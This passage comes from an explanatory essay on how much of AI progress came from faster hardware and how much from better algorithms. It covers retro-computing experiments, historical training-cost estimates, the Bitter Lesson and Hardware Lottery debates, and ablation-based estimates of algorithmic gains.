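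**Better starting weights** reduce the problem. A layer with n inputs per unit typically multiplies a signal by about √n times the size of the random starting weights. With 1,000 inputs and weights of about 0.01, the factor is about 0.3, so after eight layers only about a ten-thousandth of the signal is left. If the programmer sets the typical weight to 1/√n, or about 0.03 here, the signal stays roughly the same size. LeCun's 1989 network already scaled its starting weights to the number of inputs, and Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio worked out the principle more carefully for deep networks in 2010.

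**Simpler activation functions** help for a related reason. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. Its slope is 1 for any positive total, so an active unit passes the error back without shrinking it. It is also quicker to calculate than a sigmoid. AlexNet used ReLUs throughout its hidden layers.

For several years many researchers thought that deep networks needed a more elaborate remedy called pre-training, in which each layer learned to find patterns in unlabelled data before backpropagation was used on the whole network. Schmidhuber introduced a version of this in 1991, and Hinton's group made it popular in 2006. Ciresan's record of 2010 showed that at least some important tasks did not need it. A weak signal slows learning but does not always stop it, so a GPU can partly make up for the weakness by running many more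 training steps in the same time. This works for networks with a few layers, but no computer could make up for the loss in a very deep network where the signal shrinks to a millionth of its strength every ten layers.

**Dropout** addresses a different problem, overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then fails on new ones. AlexNet could have done this because it had about 50 parameters for every training photograph. Dropout switches off a random selection of units, often half of them, each time the network processes a training example. Since no unit can depend on a particular other unit being present, the network has to learn features that are useful in many combinations. AlexNet used dropout in two of its largest layers. This lengthened training, so even this improvement depended partly on fast hardware.

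In talks he gave in the 2010s, Hinton listed what had been wrong with the neural networks of the 1980s:

- The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
- The computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers had chosen the starting weights badly.
- They had used the wrong type of activation function.

The figures for the digit reader and AlexNet fit Hinton's list fairly well. AlexNet had about 165 times as many training images, and each image contained 768 times as many numbers, so its training data was about 126,000 times larger. The two gaming cards trained it about four million times faster than the workstation had trained the digit reader. Hinton's other two problems, the activation function and the starting weights, were easy to fix once somebody had noticed them. A programmer can change either in a few lines of code, and 1990s computers were fast enough to run the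 changes.

Hinton could draw up this list only after deep networks had succeeded. In 1995, a researcher whose network failed could not tell which of the four faults had caused the failure, or whether the whole approach was wrong. Slow computers made it harder to find out, because checking each possibility could take days or weeks.

### Did the boom start with AlexNet?

Schmidhuber objects to histories that start with AlexNet. His group's networks had been winning international contests since 2009, when one of them won three competitions for reading connected handwriting in French, Farsi and Arabic. That network was an LSTM, a design that keeps the error signal from vanishing over long sequences. DanNet then won four image contests in a row before the ImageNet deadline of 30 September 2012:

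| Deadline | Contest |
|---|---|
| May 2011 | Chinese handwriting |
| August 2011 | Traffic signs |
| March 2012 | Dividing images into regions |
| September 2012 | Detecting cancer in medical images |

DanNet recognized the traffic signs better than people did, and Schmidhuber calls this the first superhuman result in an international visual pattern recognition contest. Like AlexNet, DanNet was a deep convolutional network that ran on GPUs.

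Schmidhuber acknowledges a conflict of interest, since much of his history concerns his own team, but his dates support his main point that deep networks were already beating other methods before AlexNet. The earlier contests covered narrower tasks, however. A researcher who worked on photographs of everyday objects could have looked at DanNet's results on traffic signs and decided that the method would not help. ImageNet had 1,000 categories, and other methods had publicly failed on it for two years. AlexNet therefore convinced far more people, and the money followed within months.

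The objection moves the date when abilities took off from 2012 to somewhere between 2009 and 2011, but it doesn't refute the hardware explanation. Schmidhuber himself accepts that explanation. He titled his section on computers "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" and writes that deep learning's recent successes would have been impossible without continual improvements in hardware.

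## Could earlier researchers have succeeded with today's methods?

If slow computers held neural networks back, today's methods should have been of limited use on earlier computers. A few people have tested this by running modern programs on old machines, or on new machines slowed down to match. Others have worked out what a modern language model would have cost to train in earlier decades.

### The 1989 digit reader with modern methods

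Karpathy's re-creation of LeCun's 1989 digit reader comes closest to testing what modern methods could have achieved at the time. It appeared in 2022 as *Deep Neural Nets* on the Blog Track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The original images have probably disappeared, so he shrank digits from MNIST to the same 16-by-16 size. His copy of the network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with the 102 that LeCun's team reported. He then added later ideas one at a time, keeping each as he added the next.

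| Network | Digits misread, out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| Plus a new measure of error | 87 |
| Plus a new way of adjusting the parameters | 72 |
| Plus shifted versions of the training images | 43 |
| Plus dropout and ReLUs | 32 |

The 1989 network had one output for each digit, and training pushed the right digit's output towards +1 and the others towards −1. Karpathy instead turned the outputs into probabilities and measured the error with cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability given to the right digit. The error is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so a confident mistake leads to a strong correction. After this change the network got every training image right but did no better on the test images, so it had memorised its examples.

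AdamW, the new way of adjusting parameters, picks a separate step size for each one. It also discourages memorising by keeping the weights small. Most of the improvement came from two other ways to discourage memorising, which together cut the errors from 72 to 32. Shifting each image by up to a pixel gives the network slightly different examples on every pass, and dropout switches off random units. Both need longer training, so Karpathy increased the number of passes through the images from 23 to 80. He estimated that this would have lengthened the original training from three days to almost twelve.

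A bank would have noticed the difference between Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network and the improved version. If errors on separate digits are independent, the copy would read a five-digit amount correctly about 81% of the time, and the improved version about 92%.

More data also helped. With 50,000 training images, about seven times as many, the network made 54 errors using the 1989 methods and 24 using the modern ones. Somebody in 1989 would have had to pay for labelling those images and for the extra computing. Karpathy's run with the old methods made 100 passes through the larger set. That was about 30 times as much work as the original training, and would have taken LeCun's workstation about three months.

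After that, Karpathy found no more easy gains. A miniature transformer of about the same size did worse than the convolutional network. Many other inventions of the past thirty years, such as methods for keeping signals at a steady size from layer to layer, mainly help people train much larger networks, which need a bigger computer. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have stopped making progress without one. With photographs, this would have happened much sooner, because LeCun's workstation was far too slow to train anything like AlexNet.

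Karpathy's laptop also made the improvements easier to find, because it trained the original network in 90 seconds. Training the five versions in the table would have taken the 1989 workstation about four weeks, not counting everything he tried and dropped.

### A transformer on a 1970s minicomputer

In *ATTN/11* (March 2026), the programmer dbrll described training a transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a small DEC computer from the 1970s. The machine had 32 kilobytes of memory.

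The distinctive part of a transformer is attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw information from the others. Each position i produces a list of numbers called a query, qᵢ, and each position j produces another called a key, kⱼ. The share of its information that position i takes from position j is

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) ÷ (the sum of exp(qᵢ · kₘ) over all positions m)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Positions whose keys match the query well therefore count most.

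The network on the PDP-11 was trained to reverse a string of eight digits, turning 47496365 into 56369474, for example. It had to learn to base the first output digit almost entirely on the eighth input digit, the second on the seventh, and so on, whatever the digits were. The network had one layer and 1,216 parameters. After 350 training steps, which took five and a half minutes, it made no mistakes.

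Careful programming accounts for most of that speed. An early Fortran version would have taken about six and a half hours on the same machine. To speed it up, dbrll set separate learning rates by hand for different parts of the network, replaced fractions with scaled whole numbers, and had the computer look up exponentials in a table instead of calculating them.

So a 1970s computer could do the arithmetic of a transformer. But a few lines of ordinary code can also reverse a string of digits, and a researcher who saw this demonstration in 1976 would have had no reason to suspect that the same design could write an essay. If each training step handled one string, the whole run took about 6 × 1,216 × 8 × 350, or 20 million, operations, which is roughly 60,000 a second. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight estimates that training GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, took about 10²¹ FLOP. At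 60,000 operations a second, that would take about 500 million years.

The programmer in the PDP-11 experiment also knew beforehand that transformers work, checked the arithmetic with modern software before moving it to the old machine, and had help from AI tools. Someone in the 1970s would have had to find the design by trial and error on a shared computer.

### Chess and logic programs on old desktops

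Traditional search programs would have been easier to run on older computers than neural networks, because they don't have to be trained first. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of how slow a computer could be and still match Garry Kasparov at chess if it ran Stockfish 8, a program released in 2016. The test simulated old computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could search, and had faster and slower versions play each other thousands of times. Published speed tests then showed which old processors could search at each rate.

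Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 on a simulated computer that carried out 68 million instructions a second. A 100-megahertz 486 processor, which went on sale in 1994, carries out about 70 million. With the right program, a desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him using 30 ordinary processors and 480 specially made chess chips.

*Measuring hardware overhang* tested Stockfish with a gigabyte of memory, which, as its author admitted in a comment, was almost unheard of on a 486. This probably matters little, because a 2021 follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, found that memory changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. A more important limit is that modern methods help less on the even slower 386 processors of the 1980s. Neural-network chess programs also lose more strength on slow machines than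 Stockfish 8 does.

Fast computers helped develop Stockfish. Its developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, and the result of a single game is mostly noise. Confirming an improvement of five rating points takes roughly ten thousand games. At ten minutes a game, one desktop would need more than two months to test one change.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran a similar test on a real old computer. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The researchers collected old programs from archives and colleagues' disks, then gave old and new programs 15 minutes on each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number solved by three old programs and three new ones.

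| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Programs from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

Better programs alone raised the number of problems solved by 41, and better hardware alone raised it by 27. If the two gains had just added up, the new programs would have solved about 121 problems on the new computer. They solved 191, so about 70 of those problems needed both advances.

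Developers had also designed each program for the computers they had. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three new programs on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect this was partly because it was tuned for modern hardware. If so, the experiment understates what someone in 1999 could have done with modern ideas, because they would have adapted the ideas to their own machine. However, researchers had long used the same 200 problems to tune their programs, which may make the newer ones look better than they are.

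### What a large language model would have cost

The fastest computer of 2005 could, on paper, have trained GPT-2. IBM built BlueGene/L for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, at a cost of $290 million. By late 2005 it could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so dynomight calculates:

10²¹ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or about 41 days

This estimate assumes the machine ran at full speed throughout. At a sixth of full speed, the share OpenAI assumes for ordinary processors, training would have taken about eight months.

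*Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) uses a simulation to estimate the largest training run that could have been done efficiently in three months in 2012 with GTX 580s, the gaming cards that trained AlexNet. The estimate is 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train a model as big as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The run would have needed 16 million cards. At about $300 each, the cards alone would have cost around $5 billion, compared with about $400 million for the GPUs that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

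The simulation assumes ideal conditions, and Erdil and Besiroglu had to guess some of the hardware's properties, including network delays between cards. A real attempt would have been harder. If each card broke down once in five years on average, one of the 16 million cards would have failed about every ten seconds. A GTX 580 also draws up to about 244 watts, so the cards would have needed nearly four gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. Still, the simulation suggests that by 2012 chips were no longer an absolute barrier for anyone with billions of dollars and the right method.

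*How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026), a post by the research group MIT FutureTech, goes back much further. Its title refers to the founder of information theory, who showed in 1948 how statistics could predict the next piece of an English text. The post assumes that a current frontier model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| Year | Hardware | Estimated cost in 2026 dollars |
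|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC, an early electronic computer | $9 billion trillion |
| 2012 | Titan, the fastest supercomputer of its day | $12 billion |
| 2026 | Rented Nvidia H100 GPUs | $105 million |

ENIAC did about 500 operations a second, so it could have done at most 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations in its nine-year life. The training run would therefore have needed about 700 trillion ENIACs, each costing about $12 million in today's money to build and power for nine years. The true number would be even higher, because this estimate assumes that the machines never broke down and ignores the fact that ENIAC's electronic memory held only twenty numbers.

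The post says that the cost of computation fell 719 trillion-fold between 1946 and 2012, but its own figures give about 720 billion-fold. The cost has fallen another 114-fold since 2012, so the earlier reduction was about 6 billion times larger than the later one, not 6 trillion times as the post says. Part of the fall since 2012 comes from less precise arithmetic, because the speed quoted for Titan is for much more precise numbers than the speed quoted for the H100.

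The same mistake affects the post's comparison of hardware efficiency with investment. MIT FutureTech reports that efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment before 2012, but with the corrected figure it grew only about 1.7 times more.

The investment figure is doubtful too. The post assumes that investment grew 1.5-fold a year, which would turn one dollar into about $400 billion over 66 years. No research budget grew like that. The rate matches the growth of training compute, which doubled about every 21 months before 2010. But that growth already includes the effect of cheaper hardware. If the post has treated growth in computing as growth in spending, then cheaper hardware explains nearly all of the increase in training compute before 2012, and spending per training run hardly rose. That would strengthen the post's main argument that no budget could have made up for the inefficient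 computers of earlier decades.

### Text, failed experiments and a reason to try

These prices cover only the last step, after somebody had the training data, knew the method and had a reason to spend the money.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had recommended. That is roughly 7 billion words, or 70 times as many as in the legal documents IBM used for speech recognition. One of dynomight's readers doubted that anyone could have gathered so much suitable text in 2005, the year Reddit started.

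People had certainly written enough by then. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on text from before 1931. But most of that text stayed on paper for decades. Turning it into data took scanners, cheap storage and software that recognises printed letters. MIT FutureTech, which left the cost of producing text out of its estimates, notes that such software is itself a form of AI that improves with more computing.

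Experiments are another large omission from MIT FutureTech's $12 billion estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about 10% of it on the final training of models it released. The rest went on work such as trial runs, basic research and unreleased models. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12% and 23%. If a 2012 project had needed experiments in the same proportion, the total would have been between $50 billion and $125 billion. Even that is probably too low, because all three companies already knew that transformers worked.

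Some useful ideas, however, don't need huge experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements in methods used in the recent language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the computing it took to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 GPUs at once. This suggests that a patient laboratory could have found some modern methods much earlier. But those limits are modest only by current standards. Training GPT-2 would have occupied the fastest computer of 2005 for at least six weeks, and eight H100s are nominally about 28 times as fast as that computer.

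dynomight thinks the most important thing missing in 2005 was the knowledge that a large language model would be worth building. When the United States decided in 1961 to go to the Moon, it knew the physics and knew what success would look like. Around 2000, nobody knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost or how good they might become. In dynomight's thought experiment, civilisation collapses and people eventually rebuild the technology of 2005. They remember only that 10²¹ FLOP and a great deal of text are enough to make a useful language model. He expects that they would work out the rest and build one sooner than we did.

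Nobody can test that guess, but it fits how researchers reacted to AlexNet, a single convincing result that brought in money within months. Without such a hint, researchers had to discover through many small experiments that larger models were worth paying for, and cheaper computers made those experiments affordable.

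## How much of the progress came from machines and how much from ideas?

Cheaper computers helped researchers find better methods, so machines deserve part of the credit for the ideas. Two short essays have shaped how AI researchers argue about the rest of the credit. "The Bitter Lesson" argues that growing computing power decides which ideas win, while "The Hardware Lottery" argues that an idea's success depends on which machines happen to be available.

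### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) observes that researchers usually work as if their computers will never get faster. If computing power is fixed, the obvious way to improve a program is to add human knowledge, such as a chess master's rules about which positions are good. This helps at first, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and a simpler method that can use the extra power eventually overtakes the handcrafted program. Sutton names two kinds of method that keep improving with more computing power, search and learning.

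In chess, Deep Blue's massive search beat Kasparov while most computer-chess researchers were trying to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with the help of programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers replaced their hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with convolutional networks.

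Expert systems fit the lesson well, since XCON's hand-written rules paid off quickly but then needed constant upkeep.

In Sutton's account, cheap computing helped speech recognition only once researchers had thought of hidden Markov models, which were a good way to use it. He predicts which ideas will succeed, but not reliably when. He expects the extra computing to arrive in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. But a researcher who bet on large neural networks in 1990 made the right choice by his standard and still had to wait more than twenty years for them to succeed.

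The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied a week later that researchers had moved human ingenuity elsewhere rather than removing it. A convolutional network works well partly because people built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. If the network had to learn this from examples, Brooks thinks, it would need many orders of magnitude more training. People also choose the network's layout and label its training pictures, and he counts both as building in knowledge. Even then, important knowledge can be missing. He mentions a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign, although a person would have known that stop signs are red.

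Brooks is right about the human work, and Sutton himself lists convolution among the few assumptions that modern vision networks keep. But labelling is much easier than writing rules. The people who checked ImageNet's photographs only had to recognise a cat, whereas a knowledge engineer would have had to explain how to recognise one. Language models need even less labelling, because the next word of any text serves as the right answer.

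### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. An idea may therefore fail only because the technology it needs doesn't exist yet. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he had trouble getting parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered several of his concepts a century later, when electronics made them practical.

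Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" attributes deep learning's long delay to programming languages as well as chips. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to learn Lisp or Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Better software for neural networks, such as Torch, appeared only in the 2000s.

It is hard to prove that an idea lost for this reason, as Hooker acknowledges. Capsule networks, a design from 2017, were meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips, which are tuned for large matrix multiplications. This made large capsule networks hard to train, but it doesn't show that the design would have succeeded on different hardware.

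Without such a test, anyone can defend a failed idea by saying that the hardware it needs doesn't exist yet. For some ideas, this defense is mathematically impossible. A one-layer perceptron, for example, can't compute XOR on any computer, however fast. The defense has better support for deep networks because they succeeded once suitable hardware became available, although the networks of the 1990s also lacked data.

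Yazdanbakhsh (2025) argues in *Beyond Moore's Law* that the lottery can speed up progress as well as delay it. When an idea fits the machines people already own, many researchers can work on it at once, as they did after AlexNet. He recommends that chip engineers and AI researchers design hardware and software together. Google took this approach with its Tensor Processing Unit, a chip that did 30 to 80 times as many neural-network operations per watt as other chips of its time.

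GPUs helped neural networks succeed, and that success gave companies a reason to design chips specifically for neural networks. This makes it harder to say how much of the later progress came from hardware, because the hardware was partly a result of that success. The specialized chips also put rival ideas at a disadvantage, since each new generation suits them less.

### Measuring an idea in units of computing

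Comparing machines with ideas requires a common unit. Researchers mostly use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less training compute a new method needs to match an old method's result:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

If the old method takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a certain test score and the new one takes 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 3. Switching to the new method has the same effect as tripling the compute. If the gain is the same at every size, the new method with ten times the original compute would do as well as the old one with thirty times.

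In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the gains from better algorithms and better hardware in six fields, including game playing, SAT solving and machine learning. She found that the gains from algorithms were between 50 and about 100 percent as large as those from hardware.

In later estimates for neural networks, ideas accounted for more of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites one by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. With the methods of 2019, AlexNet's two gaming cards could therefore have trained an equally good network in about three hours instead of five or six days. Over the same seven years, chips would have improved only about 11-fold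 if their performance doubled every two years.

The other estimate is much larger. Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and concluded that better methods had reduced the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Meanwhile, the compute that developers used rose about ten-million-fold, because chips improved and developers spent more. Since the two gains multiply, a natural way to divide the credit is to count factors of ten. More compute contributed seven and better methods a little over four.

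Ho and his colleagues fitted a statistical model to published results rather than running training experiments, and they assumed that the quality of methods depended only on the date. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, objected that developers with better methods may also use more compute, which would distort the result. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", because methods could be improving as much as nine times more slowly than estimated.

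### Taking the 22,000-fold gain apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find out which ideas had produced the gain. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern part at a time with an alternative, a method called ablation. They then measured how much more compute the altered network needed to predict text as well as the original.

Their measure of error, or loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next.

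Most of the gains were small. Moving normalization (the step that keeps signals at a steady size) earlier in each layer gave a gain of 1.87. A better rule for adjusting the parameters gave 1.67, a better way of marking each token's position gave 1.44, and a new activation function gave 1.17. Different schedules for shrinking the parameter adjustments during training made less than 5% difference.

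The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four modern parts together, they measured a total gain of 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than an original Model T because the engine doesn't fit the other parts, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

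They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017. At this small scale, the tested changes together gave a gain of 7.9. Published estimates for ideas they didn't test, including better data, raise the total to about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained a series of LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The transformer's advantage grew as the networks improved:

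| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9-fold |
| Loss of 4.4, a better result | 29-fold |
| Compute level of 2017, extrapolated | About 77-fold |

The two designs improve at different rates. Even a perfect model cannot predict every word, so Gundlach and colleagues subtracted a loss of 1.9 that they assumed no network could remove. For training compute C, the remaining loss was approximately:

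- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Setting the two expressions equal shows how much compute the LSTM needs to match a transformer:

LSTM compute = constant × (transformer compute)^(0.093 ÷ 0.067) = constant × (transformer compute)^1.39

Dividing both sides by the transformer's compute gives the compute-equivalent gain, which grows as (transformer compute)^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies this gain by about 2.5. But a transformer with parts from about 2017 improved almost as fast as the modern one, with an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements helped about equally at every size.

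The other idea whose value depended on scale was a better way to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on the network. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would make the network about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each in this example, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way.

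Kaplan's mistake mattered little until developers had much larger computers, although correcting it required no new hardware. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the newer recipe gives a gain of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they give for a notable model in 2023.

At the 2023 level, Gundlach and colleagues estimate these gains:

- Replacing LSTMs with transformers: 352-fold
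- Dividing the budget better: 3.7-fold
- Everything else they counted: 2.6-fold

Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together for 88%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small untested ideas or errors in their extrapolation could explain the difference.

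### Why the transformer suited parallel chips

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time. At each step it combines the new token with a summary of everything before it, so it can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps in a row. Programmers can process many texts in parallel, but the steps for each text still have to run in order.

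A transformer uses attention instead, so each position can draw information directly from earlier ones. Because the whole text is already known during training, the computer can calculate the queries for all 1,000 positions in one matrix multiplication and the keys in another, then compare all the queries with all the keys in a third. The number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, perhaps a few dozen, not on the length of the text.

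In return, attention has to compare every position with every other, which takes about a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and four million for 2,000. Doing these one by one would take a long time for a long text, but a GPU can do many at once. This advantage mostly disappears when a trained model generates text, because it has to produce each token before it can choose the next.

Beren Millidge (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, suggests that the transformer may have been the first design both general enough to learn almost any pattern in a sequence and easy to train in parallel. The transformer also helps with vanishing gradients, because each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it, so the error signal has a direct path back to the early layers.

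Even so, the original transformer was poorly suited to the hardware when texts were long. It needed so much memory that the chips did almost no useful arithmetic, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains. A change in 2019 reduced the memory needed but made the results worse, and later versions recovered most of the lost quality.

Compute-equivalent gain counts operations rather than hours, so it leaves out the benefit of parallel training. The transformer therefore had two advantages over the LSTM, since it needed fewer operations and a GPU could do them faster. The first advantage bears on Hooker's argument, because the transformer seems to have been a better idea as well as lucky in suiting GPUs. If it had succeeded only because it suited them, the two designs should have performed about equally well with the same number of operations.

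### How reliable are these figures?

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or about 1.16 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 level is about 65,000 times higher, so Gundlach and colleagues had to assume that the trend they measured in small networks continued over that whole range.

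A small error in the exponents greatly changes the total gain over such a wide range of compute. If the gap between the exponents for LSTMs and transformers is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays fixed, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in either case, so that conclusion is more reliable than the 3,360-fold total.

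The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned both designs and tried an LSTM with a second layer, which did worse. But researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have published very little about large LSTMs. With equally careful tuning, LSTMs might have improved faster.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model has many specialised parts and uses only a few for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume this gives a constant twofold gain over an ordinary transformer. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models therefore shows no growth in algorithmic efficiency when compared with ordinary transformers, but seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs. This apparent growth requires no new inventions, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows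 as developers use more compute.

The twofold figure may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a sevenfold gain from mixture-of-experts at 10²² FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. The studies disagree widely about the size of the gain, but both found that it increases with compute, and either estimate would increase the share of progress that depends on scale.

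Scale can't explain all of the progress, though. Ho points out in his piece for Epoch AI that models had improved over the previous year even though training compute had grown little. He thinks better data is a likelier explanation.

### Better data as a third cause

Most estimates of algorithmic progress count any improvement that extra compute can't explain, so they include better data. Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this makes the term misleading. Ho notes that if methods improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He finds it hard to believe that the modest differences in their design could account for a gain that large.

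Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained small models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for the same switch in recipes.

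The 2019 collection resembled the text OpenAI used for GPT-2. The 2025 collection drew on a much wider crawl of the web, and its makers trained a program to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Most of the improvement came from collecting and selecting text more carefully, not from people writing better text, and that takes both ideas and computing.

Patel and Han warn that carefully selecting training text probably helps small models more than large ones. A small model has little room for useless text, while a very large one may benefit more from extra text of lower quality. They also think improved training recipes mattered mainly because they kept large runs from failing, a benefit that tests on small models can't show.

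Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give a total of 44, but Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The estimates for neural networks now look like this, with the yearly averages worked out from the totals:

| Estimate | Subject and period | Total gain | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 1.7-fold |
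| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | About 15-fold | 1.6-fold |

Ho's own best guess for current progress is much higher, about tenfold a year, but his range runs from twofold to fiftyfold. The guess includes the training that models receive after they learn to predict text, which the language-model estimates in the table mostly leave out.

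*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides the credit in another way, using scores on a standard test. From Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the odds of a correct answer rose about twelvefold, and the compute used in training rose about 5,000-fold. Methods shared across the industry accounted for about a doubling of the odds. The remaining sixfold increase came from extra compute, methods private to each company and differences between individual models.

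Better methods let Nvidia's small Minitron model roughly match an older Google model while using a fiftieth as much training compute. Shared and private methods contributed about equally to the saving. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model, and part of the saving comes from not counting the large amount of compute already used to train that model.

### Ideas that need large machines

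Someone who trained only small models would have seen much less progress than the leading companies did. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain in a decade, compared with 32-fold from better chips. At the compute levels of the largest developers, the gain from algorithms was in the thousands, which exceeded the gain from chips.

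Forethought makes a similar comparison using figures from an earlier version of the same study. Between 2017 and 2025, the estimated gain from algorithms was 21,400-fold for developers who kept increasing their compute. If they had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer.

This makes "hardware or algorithms" partly a false choice. A simple model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows why. Let T stand for training compute and A for the quality of the algorithms. In an extreme case, better algorithms help only as long as A is smaller than T:

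capability = T × (A or T, whichever is smaller)

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, doubling T alone raises it to 200, and doubling both raises it to 400. Of the total increase of 300, 200 needs both changes, so there is no correct way to divide that part between machines and ideas. Real progress is less extreme, but the SAT-solving experiment showed the same pattern, since about 70 problems could be solved only by running new programs on a new computer.

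Large machines can also help researchers see which ideas are good. At small scale, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was so modest that tuning the LSTM well might have hidden it. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have easily beaten an LSTM at today's scale. This supports Moravec's 1976 argument that faster computers help researchers find better methods. Large experiments also show that some ideas that looked promising in small ones are useless at scale.

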